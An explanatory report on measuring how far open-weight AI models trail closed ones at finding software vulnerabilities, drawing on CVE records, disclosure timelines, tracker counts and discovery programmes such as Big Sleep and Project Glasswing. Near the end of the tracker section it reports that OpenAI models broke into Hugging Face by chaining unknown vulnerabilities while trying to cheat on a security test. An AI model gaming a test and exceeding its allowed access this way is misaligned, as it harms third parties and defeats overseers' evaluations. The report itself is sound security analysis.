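# Real-World Vulnerabilities Found by Closed and Open-Weight AI Models: What They Show About the Capability Lag

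## How AI vulnerability finds become public, and what a capability lag is

Large language models can find security flaws by reading a program's source code, including some that its maintainers had missed for decades. In 2026 they found such flaws in the Firefox browser and in curl, a tool and code library that transfers data across networks and runs on billions of devices. Some of these models are closed, which means the developer keeps the parameters and lets others use the model only through its own service or its partners. Others are open-weight, which means anyone can download the parameters and run the model. Closed models have generally reached each new level of skill first, with open-weight models following some months later. This delay is called the capability lag, and one way to estimate it is from the public record of flaws that AI models have found.

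Using the record this way takes some care, because several parties handle a flaw before the public can read about it. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue in which each entry has an identifier, a description and sometimes a credit to the finder. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit in a way that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it.

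### One bug in curl

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model and gave it only to selected organisations, saying it was dangerously good at finding and exploiting flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, accepted an offer of access through the Linux Foundation but was still waiting weeks later. Someone who already had access eventually ran the model on curl's code and sent him the results, which arrived on 6 May.

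*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report on curl that covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The model had confirmed them itself by rechecking the source code for each candidate. Curl's security team spent several hours reviewing the five and accepted one as a vulnerability, which it rated low in severity. Three of the others were false positives because they described shortcomings already covered in curl's documentation, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

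Stenberg wrote about the find on 11 May but held back the details until curl's next release. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers privately, they prepare a fix, and the details come out on an agreed date. The period of silence before that date is the embargo. The CVE Program does not require any particular disclosure policy, though its rules list an embargo among the common elements of one. According to curl's advisory (2026), the project notified a private mailing list for makers of operating systems on 17 June. On 24 June it released version 8.21.0, with a patch by Stefan Eissing, and published the advisory, which credits "Andrew Nesbitt (powered by Mythos)". Publication came 49 days after the report, for a minor flaw in a project that handles security reports well.

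Someone also has to accept a find as a vulnerability. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, and the one with the most appropriate scope, often the maker of the affected product, gets the first chance to decide. Curl makes this decision for its own code. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) describes how a reporter contested one of curl's refusals. MITRE, the non-profit that acts as the programme's secretariat, asked curl for its reasons on 28 May and again on 15 June, and on 24 June it ruled that the issue was not a vulnerability. Anyone counting AI finds therefore has to choose between what models or reporters claimed and what maintainers accepted. For the Mythos report on curl, the first count is five and the second is one.

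The CVE record is published last. Under the CVE Program's rules, it must not be the first public disclosure of a flaw, and the numbering authority has 72 hours after disclosure to publish it. The record's date is therefore close to the advisory's, and both can be weeks or months later than the find. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, mentioned thirteen CVE announcements waiting for the next release. By 24 June Stenberg had eighteen to publish, the most so far for one curl release. None of them would have been in the CVE catalogue in early June.

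### What a credit line leaves out

The rules forbid crediting people, organisations or tools in a record's description, but allow it in an optional field and in the maintainer's own advisory. A model's name therefore becomes public only if someone chooses to include it.

Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Mythos, reported a "use after free" flaw in Firefox's JavaScript engine after twenty minutes of work. In this kind of flaw, a program keeps using memory that it has already given up. One Anthropic researcher reproduced the flaw on a separate virtual machine, two colleagues checked it again, and the team then filed a report with a proposed patch in the bug tracker of Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says that the reports came with small test cases that let Mozilla's engineers reproduce each issue quickly, and that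 fixes began to land within hours. The collaboration resulted in 22 CVEs.

All 22 appear in the advisory for Firefox 148 that Mozilla (2026) published on 24 February. The advisory credits each one to the same seven people "using Claude from Anthropic" but gives no version, so a reader who has only the advisory cannot tell whether the model was Opus 4.6 or another Claude model. Measuring lag requires the version because it identifies the model's release date.

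Counting CVE entries can also mislead, because one entry may cover many bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says the company groups bugs reported by its own staff into "rollup" CVEs. For Firefox 150, it put 316 bugs, 271 of them found by Mythos Preview, into three entries. Mozilla also usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, though it made an exception for a small sample of these.

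### Closed models, open-weight models and the time between them

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, defines closed models as those whose parameters are private and which others access through interfaces the developer controls. It defines open-weight models as those that anyone can download, run and modify.

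Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people who study them rent a copy on somebody else's servers. AISI did so, using hosts other than the models' developers. A rented model still counts as open-weight because anybody with enough hardware could run the same parameters without asking the company's permission. A model is not open-weight until its parameters are public. In August 2026 the Chinese laboratory Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said that it would hold the weights back for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those two weeks, outsiders could not have run GLM-5.3 independently of Z.ai.

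The distinction matters because a closed model's developer can monitor use, block requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model. AISI notes that these safeguards are permanently lost once the weights are public, since users can remove the model's trained refusals and run copies unmonitored. The lag therefore limits how long defenders have to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before the same capability is available without the developer's safeguards. AISI calls this "preparation time" and puts it at four to seven months on its own tests. This estimate is best read as an upper limit. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, but curl didn't get its report until 6 May, so it had about a month less to prepare.

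### The model, the harness and the exploit

Models find browser bugs only with the help of a harness, the software that gives them code, tools and instructions and checks their output. In Mozilla's early audits, models such as GPT-4 read risky code and reported what looked wrong, but the false positives made the method useless at scale. Mozilla's later harness let the model write and run test cases, so suspected flaws that it couldn't reproduce in the running browser could be dismissed. Mozilla credits the improvement to both better models and better harnesses, and says that swapping in a new model is trivial once the whole pipeline exists.

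If the people using closed models also have better harnesses, the gap in results will look like a gap between models. Niels Provos, a security researcher, removed that difference by building an open-source harness called IronCurtain and changing only the model. In IronCurtain, a central agent keeps a journal and decides which specialised agent to run next. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (Provos, 2026) reports new vulnerabilities found with this set-up, including one found with the open-weight GLM 5.1 on Z.ai's servers, and concludes that discovery is "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem".

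His own figures support a milder conclusion. GLM 5.1 used an average of 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per investigation, against roughly 10 million for the Claude models, and a smaller version of the open-weight model Qwen could not run the workflow at all. Provos acknowledges that the quality of the model sets a floor. A good harness can help a weaker model succeed, though it will need more attempts, but only if the model is good enough to use the harness.

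Vulnerability discovery, which means finding a flaw that someone can confirm, is also a different skill from exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Anthropic then gave the model the flaws it had reported and asked it to exploit them. Several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, produced only two working exploits, and those worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections.

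Vulnerability discovery and exploit development need not advance together either. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI could not say how much Mythos had improved discovery. Vulnerability reports from companies with access to it had risen sharply, but so had spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. An open-weight model could thus be close behind in discovery and far behind in exploit development, or the other way round, and a single lag for "cyber capability" would hide the difference.

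### Defining the lag

Let c stand for some level of capability, for example finding a previously unknown memory error that maintainers confirm in a mature library. Let t_closed(c) be the date when the first closed model reaches that level and t_open(c) the date when the first open-weight model does. The capability lag is

L(c) = t_open(c) − t_closed(c).

A positive value means that open-weight models trail. The lag is measured separately for each capability level, so it can be short for easy bugs and long for hard ones. If no open-weight model has reached level c yet, t_open(c) is undefined, and we know only that the lag is at least as long as the time since t_closed(c).

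The formula leaves open which event to date. A model has a release date, its find has a date, and the publication of the find has another. Suppose that a closed and an open-weight model each find a flaw of the same difficulty, on these invented dates within one year:

| Event | Closed model | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the model | 1 January | 1 June | 5 months |
| Find | 1 March | 1 July | 4 months |
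| Publication | 1 May | 1 December | 7 months |

All three answers are correct for the event they date. Comparing dates from different rows is worse, because it gives a lag of one month from the publication of the closed model's find to the open-weight model's release, but eleven months from the closed model's release to the publication of the open-weight model's find.

The spread comes from delays between a model's release and the find or its publication. If d is that delay and L is the lag between the release dates, the measured lag is L + (d_open − d_closed). The delays cancel only if they are equal, and there is little reason to expect that. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's access programme for Mythos came with up to $100 million in credits, while Provos was running a research prototype. More searching leads to earlier finds, so this imbalance tends to make open-weight models look further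 behind than they are. The closed model's delay can be negative, because its developer can use it before releasing it.

It is easy to use the wrong publication date when a post has been republished. The feed of Provos's website dates his post to 29 April 2026. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published the same text on its blog on 11 August as *Finding zero days with any model*. Someone who saw only the second version would overestimate the lag by 104 days.

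### Three ways to measure it

The most direct measure is the lag between first reported finds, which is the time from the first confirmed find of a given kind with a closed model to the first with an open-weight model. It is based on real software and maintainers' verdicts. But it includes every delay just described, and it depends on only two events, so an older, unpublicised find could displace either one.

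Researchers can remove much of that noise by running several models in the same harness on the same code and comparing the release dates of the ones that succeed. Provos took the first of these steps with a flaw that he had committed to the OpenBSD operating system in 1998 and that Mythos had made famous. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 all reproduced it in the IronCurtain harness. Such a test covers only the models tried, so the true lag is longer than the measured one if an older closed model would also have succeeded, and shorter if an older open-weight model would have. The test also measured rediscovery, because the bug was already public, and Provos had pointed the harness at the right code.

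The lag between equal benchmark scores can be measured without any real finds. An evaluator gives many models the same set of tasks, pairs each open-weight model with the earliest closed model that scored about as well, and subtracts the release dates. With dozens of tasks, the result depends less on luck than one based on a single bug, and anyone with the tasks can repeat the measurement when a new model appears. But the lag covers only the skills the tasks test, and when Epoch AI looked in June 2026 for benchmarks for finding vulnerabilities in source code, it knew of none on which the best models still had room to improve.

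## What vulnerability databases and trackers record about AI finds

Counts of the CVEs that AI systems found range from about 60 to more than 1,000. None includes the breakdown by closed and open-weight models that an estimate of the capability lag would need.

Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, published the earliest count in *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed* (2026). It counted 60 to 65 CVEs credited to AI up to 22 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It included a CVE only if the software maker's advisory, the CVE record or an authoritative post about the disclosure explicitly credited AI. Sonatype compared these with more than 3,200 finds that companies had claimed but not yet published. About 3,000 of the 3,200 are Sonatype's estimate, because Anthropic had said only that Mythos found "thousands".

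After the same announcement, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, started a list of CVEs attributed to Anthropic (Garrity, 2026, *The First CVE Wave*). He later combined it with a tracker kept by the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative at the University of California. In July, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported 1,061 vulnerabilities "attributed to AI-assisted discovery" across the two lists. Garrity doesn't say how many came from each, but he found only 126 published CVEs from Anthropic's disclosure programme, so the Berkeley tracker probably supplied most of the total.

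*Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), published by the security company Securin on 29 July, gives a much smaller number. It compares 186 "publicly attributed" AI-discovered CVEs (185 in some passages) with the rest of the year's CVEs. On the same day AISLE, a company whose AI system searches source code for flaws, said in *HoF-Bench* (2026) that it had been credited with more than 280 CVEs, which is more than Securin had found for all finders together.

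| Count | Date | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype, public | 22 April 2026 | CVEs with an explicit credit to AI | 60–65 |
| Sonatype, unpublished | 22 April 2026 | Finds that companies claimed but had not published | more than 3,200 |
| Garrity | July 2026 | Entries on his Anthropic list or the Berkeley tracker | 1,061 |
| Verma | 29 July 2026 | "Publicly attributed" AI-discovered CVEs | 186 |
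| *HoF-Bench* | 29 July 2026 | CVEs credited to AISLE's system alone | more than 280 |

### Why the totals differ

The dates explain some of the spread, since Sonatype stopped counting before most Mythos finds could have become public. They don't explain the difference between Garrity and Verma, who published in the same month. "AI-assisted" is a loose term that includes finds where a person did part of the work. For instance, a researcher at the security company Horizon3 who found a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a messaging server, described the work as 80% Claude and 20% "gift-wrapping by a human".

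A stricter counting rule can greatly reduce the number of CVEs credited to AI. Sonatype mentions a 15 April tally in which only one CVE was directly tied to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme for Mythos. In April, AISLE claimed to have found more than 180 CVEs, and Sonatype could confirm about 26 of them under its own rule.

The trackers also contain errors. Sonatype lists five CVEs credited to AISLE in curl 8.18.0, released on 7 January 2026. According to AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, the company found five CVEs in curl over a longer period, and only three of them were in that release, so two seem to have the wrong date in Sonatype's list. An error this small has little effect on a total, but it matters to anyone looking for the first find of a given kind.

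Garrity and Verma reached opposite conclusions from different lists of AI finds. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of his 1,061 vulnerabilities, or 1.3%, and concluded that AI finds were no more likely to be exploited than others. Verma found that attackers had exploited 4 of 185, or 2.2%, and concluded that AI finds were about four times as likely to be exploited. They also used different baselines. Garrity calculated his, 1.4%, by dividing the number of newly exploited flaws, including old ones, by the number of CVEs published in the same half-year. Verma's, 0.5%, covers only CVEs from 2026. That makes it fairer for a list of recent finds, but four exploited flaws are too few to support a strong conclusion.

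### The missing model

Anthropic's public dashboard is the largest record kept by a model's developer, but it does not show which model found each vulnerability. Its entry for CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, gives the project's name, the type of bug, its severity, an internal reference number and a short title (Anthropic, 2026). The dashboard's totals combine finds by Mythos Preview and "other Claude models". Sonatype attributes the FreeBSD flaw to Mythos in its own ledger.

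The security company Trail of Bits publishes a similar tracker of its own work on open-source projects, which lists 2,036 potential bugs reported and 466 fixes merged. Its table has columns for project, severity, issue and fix. Neither Garrity nor Verma breaks down his total by model.

Sonatype comes closest. Its ledger has a "discoverer" column, but the column mixes models with companies. Some entries name "Claude Opus 4.6" or "Claude (Mythos)", while others name only AISLE or XBOW, a company that runs automated security tests. Sonatype's approximate totals for each discoverer can still be sorted by type of model:

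| Type of model | Public CVEs to 22 April 2026 | Discoverers in Sonatype's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | about 32 | Claude (about 31) and Horizon3's find with Claude |
| Open-weight | 0 | none |
| Mixed | 0 | none |
| Unstated | about 30 | AISLE (about 26), XBOW (3) and one other |

The zero for open-weight models is weak evidence that they had found nothing. Nearly half of the CVEs come from companies whose models the ledger doesn't identify, and any of those companies could have used an open-weight model. The count also ended a week before Niels Provos reported a new vulnerability found with GLM 5.1. Anthropic has a commercial reason to have Claude credited in advisories, whereas a company that uses someone else's open-weight model has little to gain from naming it.

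Some finders say almost nothing about their models. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes a discovery system built on "multiple leading frontier AI models" but doesn't name them in its summary. When several models work on one find, crediting only one would be misleading. Other finders hide that they used AI. AISLE's system first reported bugs to curl under the pseudonym "Giant Anteater", and a tracker of AI finds that relied on that name would have had no reason to include those bugs.

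The CVE Program could fix part of this by asking AI companies to name the model that found each flaw. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets AI companies apply to issue CVE identifiers for flaws their models find. They must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each find, and identify the affected versions of the product, but they do not have to name the model. These companies could easily fill in a field for the model and its version, since they already know both.

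Researchers have instead had to work from published accounts of AI systems. For their preprint *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 50,000 sources and built a dated map of what AI systems had done on real software. Each claim has an "access tier", which ranges from internal use at a laboratory to open weights. They concluded that open-weight models followed closed ones within months in discovering and validating vulnerabilities. This is much closer to the comparison needed here than any CVE count, but it dates the highest level of skill shown in published claims and does not show what share of the CVEs in the catalogue came from open-weight models.

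### Twelve vulnerabilities in OpenSSL

A release of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, shows the danger of guessing which model made a find when the record doesn't name one. On 27 January 2026 the project published fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, some of them in code from the 1990s, and AISLE had found all twelve. Auditors and automated testing tools had checked this code for decades, so these are among the most impressive AI finds on record, and it would be useful to know which model made them.

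Intelligibberish's *AI Finds 12 Zero-Days in OpenSSL That Humans Missed for 25 Years* (2026) attributes the twelve finds to an analyser "powered by Claude Opus 4.6". But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, nine days after OpenSSL published the fixes. Early access to the model could explain this, but the identifiers make that less likely. Ten of the twelve begin with "CVE-2025", and the year in an identifier normally shows when the numbering authority reserved it. OpenSSL therefore probably knew about those ten by the end of December, at least five weeks before the model came out. The article may have confused AISLE's work with Anthropic's announcement on 5 February that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software.

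The credits for the twelve OpenSSL vulnerabilities identify the company, AISLE, but not a model, so the twelve belong in the "unstated" row. Sonatype's ledger records that OpenSSL's advisory credits AISLE for all twelve. Daniel Stenberg of curl, whom AISLE quotes, wrote that "people at Aisle" had reported them. AISLE's announcement, *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, attributes the finds to "our AI system".

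Putting AISLE's twelve OpenSSL finds in the "closed" row would distort the lag. It would credit them to a particular closed model on a particular date, and any later open-weight find of similar difficulty would then appear to trail by a measurable number of months. If AISLE had used an open-weight model for even one of the twelve, the same OpenSSL release would be evidence of a very short lag. AISLE has since tested models outside the top tier on its own past finds, but those tests can't establish which models it used in 2025.

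### The rise in CVEs at 21 organisations

Epoch AI avoided the problem of credits by counting every CVE of high or critical severity from 21 organisations, no matter who found it. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. In a later count, Epoch AI (2026) found about 1,550 such CVEs in June and about 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of roughly 490 before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI had earlier put that record at about 440. Organisations keep revising their entries, so the April and May percentages could also shift a little.

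The 21 organisations include Microsoft, Google, Apple, Mozilla and the Linux kernel project. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), each makes widely used products or runs a major open-source project, and has published at least 50 CVEs since 2020. These criteria exclude many poor-quality reports, but a change in how an organisation issues CVEs can still look like a change in how many vulnerabilities are found. After Linux became a CVE numbering authority in February 2024, it began assigning CVEs to thousands of bug fixes, and its CVE count jumped.

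More importantly, spending on the search rose at the same time as the count. Epoch AI points to Anthropic's credits for its partners and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. We therefore can't infer from the spike how far Mythos was ahead of earlier closed models, let alone open-weight ones.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) removes some of the doubt by comparing the large American firms in Glasswing, which had access to Mythos, with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. Their disclosures had nearly doubled by March, before the public announcement, when the first partners were already using the model. The Chinese firms' disclosures did not increase comparably.

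Mosk's estimate is good evidence that joining Glasswing led firms to publish more vulnerabilities, but it measures the effect of the whole package, including the credits, rather than the model alone. It also does not measure the gap between closed and open-weight models. The Chinese firms could use models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Z.ai, which have released open weights, but Mosk did not observe which models they used or how much they spent on searching their code. Chinese firms also work under different disclosure rules.

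Only a small part of the overall rise in CVEs is credited to AI. Epoch AI's monthly figures for all numbering authorities add up to 34,904 CVEs in the first half of 2026, about 11,300 more than the 23,590 in the first half of 2025. Even if all 1,061 of Garrity's AI-credited vulnerabilities had appeared in those six months, they would make up less than a tenth of the increase. AI probably accounts for much of the remainder too. GitHub's CVE output had risen by 476% when Garrity looked in May, and GitHub said no single reporter was behind more than about 3% of the volume, which is consistent with many people gaining access to better tools. Chrome's output had risen by 563%, but Garrity found no confirmation of which tools Google had used. Microsoft credited AI for the surge when it fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update (The Next Web, 2026), but that general statement doesn't identify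 the model behind any one flaw.

### Finds that stay out of the record

Anthropic's policy was to publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, with an optional 45-day extension. On that basis, Sonatype forecast that the number of public AI-discovered CVEs would have to rise about fiftyfold by early September as the embargoed finds became public. Sonatype said that if it didn't, Anthropic's claim "was inflated".

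Anthropic's reports did not lead to a flood of CVEs. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, and these had led to 230 CVE records, or about one for every 22 reports. Another 503 identifiers were GitHub Security Advisories, a separate series that GitHub runs, and some finds have both. Sonatype's test was a bad one because it assumed that a reported flaw becomes a CVE when the deadline passes. Maintainers had patched only 629 of the reported flaws, and Anthropic lets them decide whether to publish an advisory. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an independent check and says that these may include false positives.

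Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by November, and Anthropic says that human review is what limits the rate of disclosure. This backlog delays the publication of closed-model finds, but a small team with one find from an open-weight model has no such queue. Measuring by publication dates could therefore make the lag between closed and open-weight models look shorter than it is.

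Anthropic's ledger could help with this problem. For each find, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but anyone can check the full report against it later. Once Anthropic has notified the maintainer, it adds the date of discovery. Measuring the lag between finds requires this date, which CVE records rarely give. However, the dates come from Anthropic's own records, and without the model's name they can't be matched to a release.

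Some flaws get fixed but never receive an entry. A message archived by Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, gives the dashboard's figures for 22 May. Maintainers had by then patched 97 of Anthropic's finds, and 88 of those had a CVE or a GitHub advisory. They had fixed the other nine silently, without announcing a vulnerability. The same subtraction doesn't work for the November figures, because they include identifiers for flaws not yet patched.

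Attackers have good reason to keep the flaws they find secret. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. If that still holds, many flaws that attackers found with AI in 2026 will not appear in the catalogue until 2027, and their entries are unlikely to include any reference to a model. Garrity notes that Google's Threat Intelligence Group has already written about adversaries using AI to exploit vulnerabilities.

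The best-documented case of AI finding and using zero-days outside normal disclosure involved no human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Epoch AI says they chained together at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. The public knows which models were responsible because OpenAI was running them and reported the incident. No developer can make such a report when attackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, so the public record is most likely to be missing finds made with open-weight models, which would shorten the measured lag.

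## Discovery programmes and the models behind them

CVE records rarely include the name of the model that found the vulnerability. Companies that run discovery programmes usually name it, often because it is their own product, so most of the dates for closed models come from their announcements. The vulnerability counts in these announcements are harder to use because they depend on who checked the finds and how far a person had already narrowed the search.

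### The first finds, 2024 and 2025

Big Sleep is an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days. In early October 2024 it found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report. Google announced the find about a month later, which is why some accounts date it to November.

Google Project Zero (2024) believed its SQLite finding was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The claim is limited to exploitable flaws because Team Atlanta, a competitor in the US defence research agency DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, had found a less serious flaw in SQLite earlier that year. Google chose SQLite for its own test because of that earlier discovery.

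The Big Sleep team did much to narrow the search before its agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, began. It borrowed a method from attackers, who often look for variants of bugs already fixed because they expect similar mistakes nearby. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, it gave the agent the programmer's description and the altered lines, and told it to search the current code for related, unfixed problems. The agent read the code, wrote test cases and ran them in a debugger. When one test failed because a component was missing, the agent wrote another that avoided the component. The test that finally crashed SQLite exposed a bug only loosely related to the change the agent had started from.

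Google then tried to find the same bug by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs, but had not found it after 150 CPU-hours. Even so, the team thought that a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities. The capability shown in October 2024 was therefore fairly modest, since Big Sleep found one bug from a starting point that people had helped to choose.

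Big Sleep's later finds needed less help, and within ten months the main human contribution had moved from the start of the search to the final check. In July 2025 Google revealed another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, with a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025). Another 20 flaws followed in August, in software that included a multimedia framework, an image converter and a JavaScript engine. A Google spokesperson quoted by Dataconomy (2025) said that the agent had found and reproduced each one without human intervention, and that a human expert had checked each one before Google reported it.

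It is less clear which model made the later finds. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* describes the system only as Gemini-powered, and Google had released newer versions of Gemini since the first find. Google's *A summer of security* directs readers to a public issue tracker that lists all of Big Sleep's disclosed vulnerabilities. Readers can use the tracker to keep a running total, but that total could combine finds by several versions of Gemini.

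The next well-known find came from an independent security researcher, Sean Heelan. In May 2025 he described how OpenAI's o3 had found a use-after-free flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had been testing whether o3 could rediscover a different bug he had already found there. He chose the code, ran the model on it repeatedly and read the reports, one of which described the new flaw. There was roughly one true report for every fifty false ones, so the find depended on an expert willing to read through them all.

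OpenAI's programme, Aardvark, began as a private test in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* names GPT-5 as the model. Aardvark is built into the tools that programmers use, and OpenAI had run it on its own code and that of several partners before the launch. eSecurity Planet's *Aardvark* reports that the agent identified 92% of the vulnerabilities in a benchmark of known and artificially planted flaws, and that its work on open-source projects had led to ten CVEs. Only the ten CVEs count as finds of previously unknown flaws, because the testers already knew where the benchmark's bugs were.

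In March 2026 OpenAI renamed the product Codex Security and offered it to paying customers. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* (2026) says that the system had scanned 1.2 million commits (recorded code changes) and detected 792 critical vulnerabilities. The system automatically checks its findings to reduce false positives, but the 792 are still only detections and can't be compared with the ten CVEs. The model is also described less specifically than before, as OpenAI's "frontier models" instead of "GPT-5".

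### Five hundred flaws from Opus 4.6

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and said that the model had already found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's security researchers put the model in an isolated test environment before its release and gave it little or no prompting. The Hacker News (2026) adds that Anthropic used no specialised harness, and names Ghostscript (which processes PDF and PostScript files), OpenSC (which handles smart cards) and CGIF (which writes GIF images) among the affected projects.

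Anthropic made these finds before it released the model, which is a real case of the negative delay described earlier.

Internal and external reviewers vetted each candidate before Anthropic disclosed it, according to VentureBeat. Their review is better evidence than a model's own verdict, but it is not the same as acceptance by the people who maintain the code. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Mozilla, which maintains Firefox, rated 14 of Opus 4.6's 22 vulnerabilities as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. The Firefox result is smaller than the 500 but more useful as a milestone, because the model is named, the search is known to have taken two weeks, and an outside organisation assessed the findings.

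### Project Glasswing, from candidates to patches

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). At the launch, Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser, and said that it had identified nearly all of them "entirely autonomously, without any human steering" (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

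Anthropic publishes a count for each stage of its search for vulnerabilities in open-source software. The May figures below come from an analysis by Echo, a software supply chain company, covered in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
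| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The 94.2% success rate may not apply to all 37,966 candidates, so Claude can't be credited with nearly 36,000 vulnerabilities on that basis. The outside firms have reviewed only about one candidate in six, and Anthropic sends them the ones it thinks most serious first. Echo made the same point in September about the May figures, saying that the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample and that the success rate may therefore describe only the strongest candidates.

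"Valid" is also a looser standard than it sounds. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the figure includes bugs someone had already reported and bugs maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code. Maintainers can be much stricter. Curl's maintainers had rejected more than half of the published reports they received from OSS Scanner, the free service through which Anthropic now sends unreviewed findings directly to maintainers.

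For the same reason, the 94.2% is not comparable to Heelan's one in fifty. Heelan counted everything o3 produced, whereas Anthropic's percentage covers only candidates that had already passed selection. Models have very likely become more precise since o3, but these two numbers don't measure the improvement.

Claude Mythos Preview's severity ratings were less reliable than its claims that a bug existed. By May, outside reviewers (in a few cases Anthropic's own staff) had assessed 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. Echo reviewed the 27 findings that had CVEs by then and found that Mythos had rated 13 too high and one too low. Only one of the eight it rated critical kept that rating. One overrated bug required the attacker to already have a privileged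 internal credential, which is hard to tell from source code alone. Counts of "critical" flaws found by any model, closed or open-weight, should therefore be discounted unless a maintainer or reviewer set the ratings.

The patch figures have attracted the most criticism. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period, some fixes had no advisory and were hard to count, and maintainers were overloaded. By November, the share of reported bugs with a patch had doubled from about 6% to 12%. The disclosure period now explains much less of the shortfall, although some reports in the November total were only days old. Overloaded maintainers are a more likely cause, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

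The security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. He also said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models, but gave no test results for that claim. Anthropic concedes part of it in its May update, which says that many generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Customers had used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Most of the outside praise for Mythos that Anthropic quotes is about its ability to carry out attacks, including its scores on two exploit-development benchmarks, and is weak evidence about discovery.

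### Duplicates and rediscovery

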